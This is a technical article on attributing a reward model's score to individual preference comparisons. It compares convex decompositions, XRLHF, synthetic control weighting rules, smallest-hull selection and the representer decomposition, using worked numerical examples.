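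|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | inside | infinitely many | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (3.5, 2.5) | on an edge | one | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (5, 2) | outside | one, of the nearest point | 1.58 | 3.5 | 3 |

A target on the surface has a decomposition that is both exact and unique, but the surface has no volume, so a new response will almost never lie on it. The other way to get both properties is to use no more than d + 1 comparisons, but training sets are usually much larger. An exact decomposition will therefore usually be one of infinitely many, and a unique one will usually leave part of the target unexplained.

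A projection can fit the target inexactly and still not determine a unique set of weights. Suppose that the only difference vectors are (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2.5, 1.5), which lie on one line, and that the target is (3, 3). The nearest point on the line is (2, 2), at a distance of 1.41. This point is half of (1, 3) plus half of (3, 1), but it is also a third of (1, 3) plus two thirds of (2.5, 1.5). The weights are not unique because the three vectors are not in general position.

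### The same problem in economics

Economists met this trade-off earlier in the synthetic control method, which estimates the effect of an intervention. It compares the treated unit, such as a state that passed a law, with a weighted average of untreated units that resembled it beforehand. The method chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise the same squared distance as XRLHF's projection. Abadie and L'Hour (2018), in *A Penalized Synthetic Control Estimator for Disaggregated Data*, point out that when a treated unit lies inside the convex hull of the untreated ones, many sets of weights may match it exactly. If it lies outside the hull and the data are in general position, the solution is unique.

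Abadie and L'Hour illustrate this with a single characteristic. The treated unit has the value 2, and three untreated units have the values 1, 4 and 5. Weights of two thirds on the unit at 1 and one third on the unit at 4 give 2. Weights of three quarters on the unit at 1 and one quarter on the unit at 5 also give 2, as does any weighted average of these two solutions. Abadie and L'Hour say this problem is rare in studies with one or a few treated units, because a unit with many characteristics is unlikely to fall inside the convex hull of the untreated units, especially when there are few of them. The problem becomes serious with large samples of individual people or firms.

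*When a perfect pre-treatment fit means nothing*, a documentation page for the statistics library mlsynth, shows both outcomes in one study. It re-examines work by Van Parys on whether two US senators who held out against the Build Back Better Act received more campaign contributions than they otherwise would have. Van Parys compared each with a weighted average of 98 other senators over nine earlier months. For Kyrsten Sinema, the match is essentially perfect, and the set of weights that produce a perfect match has 98 − 9 − 1 = 88 dimensions. The other senator's contributions lie outside the convex hull of the 98 senators' contributions, so no weighted average matches them exactly. The weights are well defined in that case, but the match misses the earlier contributions by roughly $12,600 a month.

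For Sinema, the problem depended on the size of the comparison group. With the 50 most similar senators or fewer, no perfect match existed. With 70, many perfect matches existed, but their estimates of the extra money over four months differed by only $6,700. With all 98, the estimates ranged from about $36,600 to $180,800.

In that study, different weights give different estimates, so computing the range shows that the choice of weights matters. With a reward model, every exact decomposition gives the same score, so checking the score never shows that another explanation exists.

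### How often would a new response fall inside?

A target is outside the hull exactly when it lies farther out in some single direction than every difference vector does. For (5, 2), one such direction is (3, −1), because three times the first feature minus the second is 13 for the target and at most 8 for the four comparisons. With thousands of features, a new response could be extreme in many more directions.

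Work on images by Balestriero and colleagues also led them to expect that new points in high dimensions almost always fall outside the convex hull of the training points. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that classifying images requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space. According to *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), test images lie outside the hull of their training images but much closer to it than random points would. If reward-model features behave similarly, many residuals could be small, though none of these studies used difference vectors.

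### What XRLHF's counts suggest

In each of four experiments, Liu and colleagues ran XRLHF on the unsatisfactory responses among the responses to 500 validation prompts. They report the share of responses that were unsatisfactory and the total number of comparisons XRLHF identified. The last column here is calculated from these two figures.

| Model and task | Responses explained | Comparisons identified | Comparisons per response |
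|---|---|---|---|
| opt-1.3B, dialogue | 147 | 1,073 | 7.3 |
| pythia-2.8B, dialogue | 138 | 957 | 6.9 |
| pythia-2.8B, summaries | 129 | 836 | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | 121 | 847 | 7.0 |

The 1,073 comparisons for opt-1.3B are 2.4% of the 44,800 used to train the reward model. The same appendix gives the figure as 1,037 elsewhere, which makes no difference here. If some comparisons were used for several responses, the average set was larger than the last column shows.

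*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), which introduced this family of models, lists a width of 2,048 for the 1.3B version, so a reward model built on that version in the usual way has feature vectors of that length. Explaining a typical target inside the hull would then take 2,049 comparisons, nearly twice as many as XRLHF identified for all 147 responses. Llama-2-7B has feature vectors twice as long, yet XRLHF identified about as many comparisons per response for it. So either the targets were not typical interior points of the hull, the hull had fewer than 2,048 dimensions, or the software did not decompose the targets exactly.

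The most likely reason is that the points were outside the hull. XRLHF would then have projected them onto the hull's faces, and a face can have only a few corners however many features there are. This agrees with the evidence on high dimensions, though the projection would also make the explanations inexact.

If the data are in general position, a point on a face has only one decomposition, which the projection step has already found. XRLHF's search for the closest decomposition would then change little. Its greedy algorithm would only add, with a weight of zero, every other comparison nearer than the farthest corner.

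Alternatively, the difference vectors may occupy far fewer than 2,048 dimensions. If they all lay in a 20-dimensional flat, no explanation would need more than 21 comparisons, and 147 overlapping sets of that size could together include 1,073 comparisons. Some measurements seem to support this. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the peak intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally, at 19 to 22 in six language models with 768 to 2,048 features. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds intrinsic dimensions between 5 and 38 in models with up to 4,096 features.

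These measurements are of possibly curved surfaces, but the hull depends on the smallest flat that contains the data. Balestriero and colleagues tested the difference with artificial points. When the points came from a one-dimensional curve that bent through many dimensions, the number needed to enclose a new point still grew exponentially with the dimension of the surrounding flat. When they came from a four-dimensional flat, adding dimensions around it had no effect on that number. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, measured both intrinsic and linear dimension in several models, including OPT-1.3B. They note that linear dimension, such as the number of directions that together explain 99% of the variance, should be at least as large as intrinsic dimension. They also found that dimension falls in the later layers,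 as the model turns to predicting the next word. This is consistent with a low dimension at the last layer, although a reward model's training may change it.

The closest evidence comes from *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025), in which Luo, Yang and colleagues ranked directions by how much the difference vectors of two reward models vary along them. They used each of the top 100 directions as a head and tested how well that head predicted people's preferences. Most of the best predictors ranked above 40th. This suggests that a few dozen directions capture much of what matters for preferences. But an exact decomposition must also match the target in every other direction, however little the difference vectors vary there.

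Even if the difference vectors all lay in one flat, that would not guarantee exact explanations, because the target has nothing subtracted from it and might not lie in the same flat. XRLHF would then project the target onto the flat, where it could land in the middle of the other points. In that case, the explanation would be neither exact nor unique, as with the three vectors on a line.

The software's tolerance may also contribute, because numerical solvers accept small mismatches. Some tolerance is probably necessary, because the computed projection will be slightly off its face, and an exact check would reject the face's own corners. But a loose tolerance could let the algorithm stop much too early, with a few comparisons whose weighted average only roughly matches the projected point.

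Liu and colleagues report no residuals, no solver tolerance and no counts for individual responses, so their results don't show which of these explanations are right. The residuals would be easy to compute, since the projection step already produces both points. If most are large, the targets were outside the hull and the weights leave out part of each response. If they are close to zero, the small number of comparisons in each set suggests a low effective dimension, and many other sets may fit just as well.

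## How is one decomposition chosen, and what goes wrong when the choice is hidden?

When many decompositions reproduce a score exactly, any method that prints a single list of comparisons must use a rule beyond matching the score to choose among them, even if that rule is only to stop at the first one found. In the small example, every exact decomposition has weights 5t/7, (1 − t)/2, (1 − t)/2 and 2t/7 for some t between 0 and 1. The table shows the results of applying six rules to this example.

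| Rule | What it minimises | Weights on comparisons 1 to 4 | Is the answer unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total distance (XRLHF) | the summed distances of the chosen comparisons from the target | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | unless two sets have equal totals |
| Weighted distance (penalised synthetic control) | the average squared distance from the target, using the decomposition's own weights | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | unless too many vectors lie on one sphere |
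| Smallest hull (Accountable Offline Controller) | the volume of a hull with at most d + 1 corners | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 or 0.714, 0, 0, 0.286 | not always |
| Fewest comparisons | the number of positive weights | the same two answers | rarely |
| Smallest sum of squares | Σ wᵢ² | 0.327, 0.271, 0.271, 0.131 | always |
| Greatest entropy | Σ wᵢ log wᵢ | 0.340, 0.262, 0.262, 0.136 | always |

Comparison 4 accounts for none of the score under the first two rules, either none or 57% under the third and fourth, and about a quarter under the last two.

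### Preferring nearby comparisons

XRLHF's total distance ignores the weights, so if a set allows several decompositions, the rule can't distinguish between them. Liu and colleagues write that they then take the closest one, but they don't define closeness for different weights on the same set, and their linear program has no objective that could express it.

Abadie and L’Hour avoid this problem by putting the weights into the distance. In the notation used here, they choose non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise

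|φ* − Σ wᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ wᵢ|φ* − dᵢ|².

The first term measures how far the mixture is from the target, and the second measures how far the individual comparisons are from the target. The positive number λ sets the balance between them. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the exact decomposition with the smallest second term. When λ is very large, all the weight goes to the nearest neighbour.

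In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the untreated units at 1 and 4 match the treated unit at 2 with an average squared distance of ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2. The units at 1 and 5 also match it, but with an average of ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 3, so the rule selects the first pair. For λ up to 2, the weights are (2 + λ/2)/3 on the unit at 1 and (1 − λ/2)/3 on the unit at 4. For λ above 2, the unit at 1 gets all the weight. The unit at 5 never gets any weight.

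A positive λ makes the fit somewhat worse. At λ = 1, the weights in their example are 5/6 and 1/6, and the mixture has the value 1.5 instead of 2. In the reward-model example, λ = 1 gives weights of 0.281, 0.359, 0.359 and 0, and the average margin is 1.775 instead of the score of 2. Abadie and L'Hour prove that the mixture is never farther from the target than the nearest neighbour is, which limits the error. The weights reproduce the score exactly only as λ goes to zero.

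Their uniqueness theorem, as stated in the 2018 draft, has four conditions. With p characteristics:

1. λ is positive.
2. Any p or fewer untreated units are linearly independent.
3. No p + 1 of them satisfy a single linear equation a·x = 1.
4. For any p + 2 or more of them, the characteristics, a constant and the squared distances to the treated unit are linearly independent.

The solution is then unique and has at most p + 1 positive weights. Abadie and L'Hour published the final article in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2021. According to mlsynth's summary, the article's theorem holds for any positive λ, and the summary lists no further conditions.

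The algebra behind the fourth condition rules out units that lie on a common sphere with any centre, although the draft's explanation covers only spheres centred on the treated unit. Mueller, Murphy and Tasissa (2024), in *Locality Regularized Reconstruction*, prove that if all the points lie on one sphere, every exact decomposition has the same average squared distance. Moving comparison 1 from (1.2, 1.2) to (1.5, 1.5) puts the four difference vectors on a circle. The average is then 2 for comparisons 2 and 3, for comparisons 1 and 4, and for any mixture of the two pairs. If comparison 1 moves to (1.6, 1.6), comparisons 1 and 4 become the preferred pair.

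Such ties are unlikely among raw difference vectors, except when people labelled the same pair twice. But some methods rescale all vectors to the same length, as cosine similarity does in effect. The vectors then all lie on a sphere around the origin, and the rule can't distinguish between exact decompositions.

When no such tie occurs, the solution can be described using a Delaunay triangulation, which divides the hull into triangles, or simplices in higher dimensions, so that the circle or sphere through each one's corners has no other point inside it. Abadie and L'Hour prove that only the corners of the triangle containing the mixture can have positive weight. Mueller and colleagues prove that the solution is unique for exact decompositions if the vectors span the whole space and no d + 2 of them lie on one sphere. The small example meets these conditions, although it fails Abadie and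 L'Hour's second condition because comparisons 1 and 4 lie on a line through the origin.

Either diagonal divides the kite into two triangles, but only the one between comparisons 2 and 3 gives a Delaunay triangulation. The rule therefore selects the decomposition that uses comparisons 2, 3 and 4 from the two given earlier for the nearby target (2.1, 2).

Economists have a good reason to prefer nearby units. If outcomes don't depend linearly on the characteristics, averaging two distant units can give a poor estimate for a unit between them. Abadie and L'Hour call this interpolation bias, and their penalty is meant to reduce it. A reward model's score is exactly linear in its feature vector, so an exact decomposition has no interpolation bias, however distant its comparisons are. Preferring nearby comparisons therefore needs another justification, such as people finding similar cases easier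 to understand. Which comparisons count as nearby also depends on how the features are scaled.

There is a further difficulty, which follows from an identity that Mueller and colleagues use in their proofs. For any exact decomposition,

Σ wᵢ|dᵢ − φ*|² = Σ wᵢ|dᵢ|² − |φ*|².

The last term is the same for every decomposition of a given target, so choosing the closest difference vectors on average is the same as choosing the shortest ones. In the example, comparisons 2 and 3 have an average squared length of 10, and comparisons 1 and 4 have an average squared length of 11.2. Subtracting 8 gives average squared distances of 2 and 3.2.

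A short difference vector means the two responses have similar features. Xie and colleagues showed that such a pair moves the head less than a more distant pair with the same prediction error. Other things equal, the weighted rule therefore favours comparisons that had a weaker direct effect on the head. That's acceptable if the list is used to show similar cases, but awkward if it is used to identify the data that led to the score.

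### The smallest hull

The Accountable Offline Controller of Sun and colleagues uses volume instead of distance. It selects the group of past cases whose hull has the smallest volume among all groups of at most d + 1 cases whose hull contains the target. Sun and colleagues write that the solution exists and is unique under mild conditions.

The small example contradicts the broad reading of this claim. The hull of comparisons 2 and 3 and the hull of comparisons 1 and 4 are both line segments, with zero area. Both contain (2, 2), so both are smallest hulls. The proof shows that two decompositions on the corners of the same smallest hull must be identical, but it doesn't compare different hulls.

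The weights may not be unique even on a single hull. The proof assumes that a smallest hull has affinely independent corners, because otherwise removing a corner would give a smaller hull. This reasoning fails when the hull has zero volume, since removing a corner leaves the volume at zero. For example, the three vectors on a line from the previous section, (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2.5, 1.5), have a hull with zero area that contains (2, 2), and the weights for (2, 2) are not unique. The proof works when the smallest volume is positive, though two different hulls could still have that same volume.

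For most targets, the smallest volume is positive and ties occur only by coincidence. The problem in these cases is that a small hull can be long and thin. The target (2.1, 2) lies in both the triangle of comparisons 2, 3 and 4, with area 4, and the triangle of comparisons 1, 2 and 4, with area 2.8. The smallest-volume rule selects the second triangle, but weighted distance selects the first. Comparison 1 therefore accounts for 39% of the score under the smallest-volume rule and none of it under weighted distance.

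The weights can also jump, so two almost identical responses could get very different explanations. At (1.9, 2), both rules select comparisons 1, 2 and 3 with weights of 0.06, 0.44 and 0.49. If the target moves to (2.1, 2), the weight of comparison 3 falls to 0.46 under weighted distance, but to zero under the smallest-hull rule.

In practice, Sun and colleagues look for a small hull only within a pool of the nearest cases in feature space, about twice as many as a hull needs. This keeps the examples close to the target, but it makes the result depend on distance as well as volume.

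They also varied the maximum number of examples available for building the hull. In this simulated task, the controller must balance a pendulum whose controls may be reversed, and a higher result is better.

| Number of examples | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1 | −670.51 ± 321.09 |
| 10 | −510.39 ± 311.24 |
| 20 | −1.25 ± 0.40 |
| 100 | −2.06 ± 0.55 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that redundant examples hurt performance and that the minimal hull is necessary. The figures clearly show that 10 examples were too few. The difference between 20 and 100 is much less convincing because the error ranges overlap. The experiment also never compares the smallest-volume rule with another way of choosing among exact decompositions, so it is not evidence for using that rule over others.

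In another of their experiments, two groups of examples were equally good. The controller had to cross a maze using recorded routes from four experts, which it could combine to go through either an upper or a lower gate. Sun and colleagues report that it picked one of the two solutions at random, and that the examples it cited changed to match. They then duplicated the routes of one expert who used the upper gate. The controller went through that gate in 42 of 100 runs with the original data, and in 76 with four copies of the expert's routes. Copying a point doesn't change any hull, so the definition of the smallest hull doesn't explain the shift. The copies may have filled up the list of nearest cases, or changed what the network learned.

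### A few comparisons or many

Choosing the decomposition with the fewest comparisons seldom gives a unique answer, because many different sets of d + 1 comparisons may contain the same target in their convex hulls. Finding the smallest set is also NP-hard in general, as Mueller and colleagues note. The lasso, a common shortcut that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, can't help here because the weights of a convex decomposition are non-negative and sum to one, so the penalty is the same for every decomposition.

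Minimizing the sum of squares gives a unique answer, and so does maximizing the entropy. If two different sets of weights tied for the smallest sum of squares, their average would also fit exactly and would have a smaller sum. The same argument works for entropy, which is greatest when the weights are as even as possible. Both rules treat equal shares for every comparison as the default, and depart from it only as far as an exact fit requires.

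That assumption depends on how the dataset lists its comparisons. If two people give the pair in comparison 2 the same label and the dataset lists both, the smallest-sum-of-squares rule raises that pair's total weight from 0.27 to 0.31. That may be reasonable if two labels are more evidence than one, but less so if the second label is an accidental copy of the first.

The more practical objection is that the greatest-entropy solution can be too long for anyone to read. If the target is strictly inside the hull, the solution gives some weight to every comparison. With 44,800 comparisons, the average weight is about 0.00002.

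Abadie and L'Hour argue for short explanations. When a comparison uses only a few non-negative weights that sum to one, experts can use what they know about the units to judge whether it makes sense. An ordinary regression also weights the untreated units, but it doesn't show the weights, which may be numerous, negative or greater than one. Someone auditing a reward model could likewise read seven comparisons and notice that two are mislabeled.

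Wang, Xing and Ye (2025) reply in *A L-Infinity Norm Counterfactual and Synthetic Control Approach* that a short list is transparent but not necessarily interpretable. They point to a well-known study of California's tobacco control programme, in which Utah and Nevada got the largest weights and Connecticut, which might be culturally closer to California, got the smallest. They cite earlier critics who found these weights hard to understand even after looking at the states' cigarette sales. Wang, Xing and Ye regard the short list as a by-product of the optimisation, and the choice between few and many units as a modelling decision. They propose penalising the largest weight so that no single unit dominates.

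Part of their argument is that an estimate relying on two or three states can go wrong if something unusual happens in one of them. This statistical concern doesn't apply to a reward model's score, which every exact decomposition reproduces equally well, but their point about interpretation does. In the small example, a list with only comparisons 2 and 3 is easy to read, but it would be a mistake to infer that comparisons 1 and 4 had nothing to do with the score, since those two reproduce it just as well.

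### What all exact decompositions share

Another approach is to leave the choice open and report the smallest and largest weight that each comparison can have. For comparison i, this means solving two linear programs, one that minimises wᵢ and one that maximises it, subject to

Σ wⱼdⱼ = φ*, Σ wⱼ = 1 and wⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

The mlsynth page recommends the same kind of check for synthetic controls, minimising and maximising the estimated effect. In the small example, varying t from 0 to 1 gives the results.

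| Comparison | Smallest weight | Largest weight | Possible share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5/7 | 0–43% |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0–50% |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0–50% |
| 4 | 0 | 2/7 | 0–57% |

Every comparison's minimum is zero here, but for a different target a comparison can have a minimum above zero. A response with features (3, 3) is half of comparison 4 plus a quarter each of comparisons 2 and 3. It is also 0.357 of comparison 1 plus 0.643 of comparison 4. These two decompositions give comparison 4 its smallest and largest possible weights, so it always accounts for between 67% and 86% of the score of 3. Any exact list must therefore include comparison 4, whatever rule the method uses.

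A comparison's minimum weight is positive exactly when the target lies outside the hull of all the other comparisons. Checking this takes one linear program of the kind that XRLHF already solves. A target deep inside a hull with many corners will usually stay inside when one comparison is removed, so most minimum weights would probably be zero. If the target lies outside the full hull, the programs can instead use the point in the hull nearest to it. Each comparison's minimum and maximum weights are then equal if the data are in general position.

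The ranges depend on each other. The four maximums in the table add up to 2, but the weights in any one decomposition add up to 1, so the weights cannot all be at their maximums at once. In the example, comparisons 2 and 3 always have equal weights, and comparison 1 always has 2.5 times the weight of comparison 4. A table of separate ranges omits these relationships.

Computing all the ranges takes two programs per comparison, or 89,600 for a dataset of 44,800. Computing them only for the comparisons shown to the reader would take fewer. If a comparison has a weight of 0.4 and a range of 0.38 to 0.43, the choice of rule can hardly change its weight, but if the range is 0 to 0.5, the choice can change it a great deal.

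### How much do equally exact answers differ in practice?

Abadie and L'Hour's simulations show that a list can depend strongly on the solver. With 20 untreated units and two characteristics, the standard method without a penalty spread its weight over 11.8 units on average, while the closest solution used 2.5. With 40 units, the averages were 27.6 and 2.7. With 20 units and six characteristics, the averages were almost the same, at 4.0 and 3.9, probably because most treated units were outside the hull, which generally leaves only one set of weights.

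The mlsynth page applies four solution methods to real data from the study of campaign contributions to Kyrsten Sinema, so their results can be compared. The contributions averaged about $66,000 a month, and each method matches the earlier ones to within about 13 cents a month.

| How the weights were chosen | Senators with positive weight | Estimated extra contributions |
|---|---|---|
| smallest sum of squares | 47 | $113,700 |
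| Abadie and L'Hour's penalty, λ = 10⁻⁶ | 10 | $124,600 |
| the default solver in mlsynth | 98 | $126,800 |
| the original study's solver | 96 | $130,500 |

The estimates differ by about $17,000, far less than the $144,200 range that exact fits allow. This is some reassurance for economists, who mainly want the estimate. But the lists vary from 10 senators to all 98. With a reward model, we already know the score and want the list, so the similarity of the estimates isn't reassuring.

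Computing weight ranges for a sample of the responses that Liu and colleagues explained would show how much the choice mattered there.

### Deleting data, crediting annotators and choosing a convenient answer

Liu and colleagues also use the comparisons XRLHF selects to change the reward model, through a process called unlearning. They combine the sets of comparisons for all the unsatisfactory responses and train the model to give those comparisons a lower likelihood, which reverses the original training. Unlearning doesn't use the weights. In the small example, the greedy algorithm returns comparison 1 with a weight of zero, so unlearning would treat it the same way as the two comparisons that account for the whole score.

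For the target (2.1, 2), which scores 2.05, we can calculate the effect of choosing a different list by taking one unlearning step of size 1 that changes only the head.

| Comparisons unlearned | New head | Score of the target | Score of (3, 0) | Score of (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.05 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2, 3 and 4 (closest) | (0.317, 0.317) | 1.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1, 2 and 4 (smallest hull) | (0.264, 0.344) | 1.24 | 0.79 | 1.03 |

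Both lists lower the target's score by a similar amount, so a developer who looked only at that response would be satisfied with either. But (3, 0) and (0, 3) started with equal scores, and the step using the first list keeps them equal while the step using the second does not. If they were two answers to the same prompt, the choice of list would determine whether the model scores one above the other.

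A developer might also add up the weights by annotator to find out whose judgements led to bad scores. Suppose one person labelled comparisons 2 and 3 and another labelled comparisons 1 and 4. For the original target (2, 2), the first person is responsible for anything from none of the score to all of it, depending on t, so it would be arbitrary to blame or reward either person based on a single decomposition.

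The range for a person's total share can also be narrow. If the first person labelled comparisons 1 and 2 and the second labelled 3 and 4, the first person's share is always between 43% and 50%. The contributions of individual comparisons can still vary widely, but the variations largely offset each other within each person's total. A linear program can find the range for a group by minimising and maximising the group's total contribution. Anyone drawing conclusions about annotators or a source of data should calculate this range first.

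The same freedom lets people choose an explanation that suits them. A company that preferred not to mention a particular comparison could publish the decomposition that minimises its weight. If the minimum was zero, the comparison would disappear from the list. The published weights would still reproduce the feature vector and the score exactly, so an auditor who checked the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. This can also happen without bad faith, since a developer who tries several solvers may keep the list that looks most sensible.

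The mlsynth page advises researchers to choose a rule and report it. For a reward model, it would help to fix the rule before anyone sees which comparisons it selects, and to publish it with the feature scaling and the solver's tolerance. An auditor with the difference vectors could then rerun the calculation and compare the lists. The rule would still be one choice among several, so the auditor would also need the weight ranges to know which comparisons are listed only because of that rule.

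## How does the training objective itself divide a score among the comparisons?

The head that maximises the penalised objective is a weighted sum of the difference vectors. Taking the dot product of each term with the target splits the score into one contribution per comparison. A convex decomposition, by contrast, starts from a given head and does not use information about how training produced it.

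### The representer decomposition

At the optimum of the penalised objective, L(θ) − (λ/2)|θ|², the average push from the comparisons equals the pull of the penalty:

(1/N) Σ σ(−marginᵢ) dᵢ = λθ.

The factor σ(−marginᵢ) is the prediction error. Dividing by λ gives

θ = Σ αᵢdᵢ, with αᵢ = σ(−marginᵢ)/(λN),

and the dot product with the target φ* gives the representer decomposition:

score = Σ αᵢ(dᵢ·φ*).

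The name comes from the representer theorem, by which the best solution to this kind of penalised problem is always a weighted sum over the training data. The best head takes this form because any component perpendicular to every difference vector would increase the penalty without changing any margin.

In the small example, λN is about 1.653, and the target is (2, 2).

| Comparison | Prediction error | Coefficient αᵢ | dᵢ·φ* | Contribution | Weight in ½d₂ + ½d₃ |
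|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 4.8 | 0.672 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.072 | 8 | 0.577 | ½ |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.072 | 8 | 0.577 | ½ |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 16 | 0.174 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2, the target's score. The coefficient αᵢ grows with the model's remaining error on the comparison, because the penalty pulls the head towards zero and the comparisons with the most error counteract it most. The dot product measures how similar the difference vector is to the target, and it grows with both vectors' lengths as well as their alignment.

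Comparison 1 has the smallest dot product but contributes the most, because its coefficient is about 13 times that of comparison 4 and nearly twice those of comparisons 2 and 3. Yet its weight in the convex decomposition ½d₂ + ½d₃ is zero. Convex weights would be the same for any head, even a random one, whereas the coefficients αᵢ depend on how this head was trained and are the same for every target.

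The representer decomposition also works for targets outside the convex hull. The response with features (5, 2) scores 3.5, but its nearest convex mixture reproduces only 3 of that. The response's representer contributions are 1.176, 1.226, 0.793 and 0.305, which add up to 3.5. The contributions also change smoothly with the target. When the target moves from (1.9, 2) to (2.1, 2), the contribution of comparison 3 rises from 0.570 to 0.584, whereas the smallest-hull rule drops comparison 3.

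Contributions can be negative. For a response with features (2, −1), the score is 0.5 and comparison 3 contributes −0.072, because its difference vector points slightly away from the response's feature vector. All the coefficients are positive, so each contribution has the same sign as its dot product.

The choice of decomposition matters for mislabelled comparisons. In a convex decomposition, a comparison with a negative margin can only lower the weighted average. In the representer decomposition, a negative margin means a prediction error above one half, so the comparison has a large coefficient and can greatly raise the score of a similar response. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found average margins of −5.86 and 9.16 for two comparisons in HH-RLHF. At those margins, the first comparison's coefficient would be about 9,500 times the second's. A large coefficient doesn't prove that a label is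 wrong, since a correctly labelled comparison may be hard to fit.

The drawback is that a full explanation would be long, because a prediction error is never exactly zero. Nearly all of the 44,800 comparisons in one of Liu and colleagues' experiments would contribute something to the score, and large positive and negative contributions might partly cancel. A list of only the top ten would not add up exactly to the score.

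### Are the coefficients unique?

The penalised objective has only one optimum, so the prediction errors, and therefore the coefficients αᵢ, are unique. Two comparisons with the same difference vector get the same coefficient, whereas a convex decomposition can move weight freely from one to the other.

This uniqueness comes from the formula for αᵢ. If we only require numbers cᵢ such that Σ cᵢdᵢ = θ, there are N unknowns and d equations, which leaves at least N − d free dimensions when N exceeds d. The example has two free dimensions. The head (0.5, 0.5) equals 0.125d₄, 0.125d₂ + 0.125d₃, and 0.417d₁, so each of these sums reproduces every score the model can give. But the first assigns the target's whole score to comparison 4, the second splits it between comparisons 2 and 3, and the third assigns it all to comparison 1.

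Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, describe this freedom using the matrix of dot products between training items. If the matrix sends a vector to zero, adding that vector to the coefficients doesn't change any prediction. They take the coefficients from the derivative of the loss, as this section does, because it measures how sensitive the loss is to each prediction. This is still a choice, but it is better justified than preferring short lists or nearby comparisons, provided that training reached the optimum of this objective.

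With some other losses, even the optimality condition does not always determine the coefficients uniquely. One example is the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin when the margin is below 1, and zero otherwise. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) uses it in the ranking support vector machine, a method developed to learn from comparisons between search results. A comparison with a margin above 1 has a coefficient of exactly zero, so the lists of contributing comparisons can be short. In the small example with a light penalty, the method produces the head (0.417, 0.417), and comparison 1 gets all the credit because the other three margins exceed 1.

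At a margin of exactly 1, the margin no longer determines the coefficient, because the hinge loss has a corner there and its slope can take any value between those on either side. Suppose the difference vectors are (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 2). With a light penalty, the best head is (0.25, 0.25), and all three margins are 1. A coefficient of 0.125 on (2, 2) alone produces this head, as does a coefficient of 0.0625 on each of the other two. Both sets of coefficients are optimal, and so is any weighted average of them.

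*Uniqueness of the SVM Solution* (Burges and Crisp, 1999) pointed out that a support vector machine's unique weight vector can have more than one such expansion. The paper studied classification, but Joachims showed that his ranking problem is equivalent to classifying difference vectors. *Analysis of support vector machines* (Abe, 2002) gives an example with four points at the corners of a rectangle, where the coefficients β, 1 − β, β and 1 − β are optimal for every β from 0 to 1. Squaring the hinge loss removes its kink, and then only equal coefficients are optimal. The Bradley–Terry loss has no kink either, so its coefficients are unique.

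### Kernels for comparisons

The representer decomposition uses feature vectors only through dot products. A kernel is a function k that returns the dot product of two items' feature vectors, often without computing the vectors themselves. Because each difference vector is one feature vector minus another, the score becomes

score = Σ αᵢ [k(preferred responseᵢ, target) − k(rejected responseᵢ, target)].

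A comparison therefore raises the score when the target has a larger dot product with the preferred response than with the rejected one. Suppose the pair in comparison 2 has features (5, 2) and (2, 1). Their dot products with the target are 14 and 6, which differ by 8, as in the table. If the features are (−1, 0) and (−4, −1) instead, the dot products are −2 and −10. The difference is still 8, so the comparison contributes just as much even though neither response resembles the target.

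The similarity between two comparisons i and j takes four terms:

dᵢ·dⱼ = k(yᵢ⁺, yⱼ⁺) − k(yᵢ⁺, yⱼ⁻) − k(yᵢ⁻, yⱼ⁺) + k(yᵢ⁻, yⱼ⁻),

where each y stands for a response together with its prompt. Training needs only these numbers, so a kernel also allows scores that are not linear in any short list of features.

Joachims obtained his comparisons from clicks. In one example, a user who searched for "support vector machine" clicked the first, third and seventh results. The user had probably seen the second result before choosing the third, so the third counts as preferred to the second. Likewise, the seventh counts as preferred to the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. The trained model scores a new result by a weighted sum of its similarities to results in the training data. Trained on only a couple of hundred examples, the method gave one group of users better results than Google did.

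Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, reached a similar sum from a different starting point. A Gaussian process treats the unknown scores as jointly normally distributed, and the kernel sets how strongly the scores of any two items vary together. This prior assumption does the work of the penalty. The predicted score of a new item is

Σ βⱼ k(itemⱼ, new item),

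where βⱼ is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to item j's score, at the best-fitting scores. Each comparison that item j wins adds to βⱼ, and each one it loses subtracts from it. Chu and Ghahramani use the normal distribution in place of the sigmoid, which changes the size of these pushes but not the structure of the sum.

Their sum has one term per response instead of one per comparison, so it is shorter when people compare the same responses many times. It shows which responses affect the score but combines the judgements about each response into a single coefficient, βⱼ. An auditor can split each βⱼ back into its comparisons to trace a score to individual judgements.

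Both methods assume that preferences follow from a single score, but no set of scores can represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, extend the approach to such preferences.

### From linear heads to neural networks

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) applies the decomposition to networks by treating everything below the last layer as a fixed way of computing features. Its theorem requires a squared penalty on the last layer and a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, so training doesn't have to find the best possible network. The paper's penalty is λ|θ|² without the factor of one half, so its formula divides by 2λN instead of λN.

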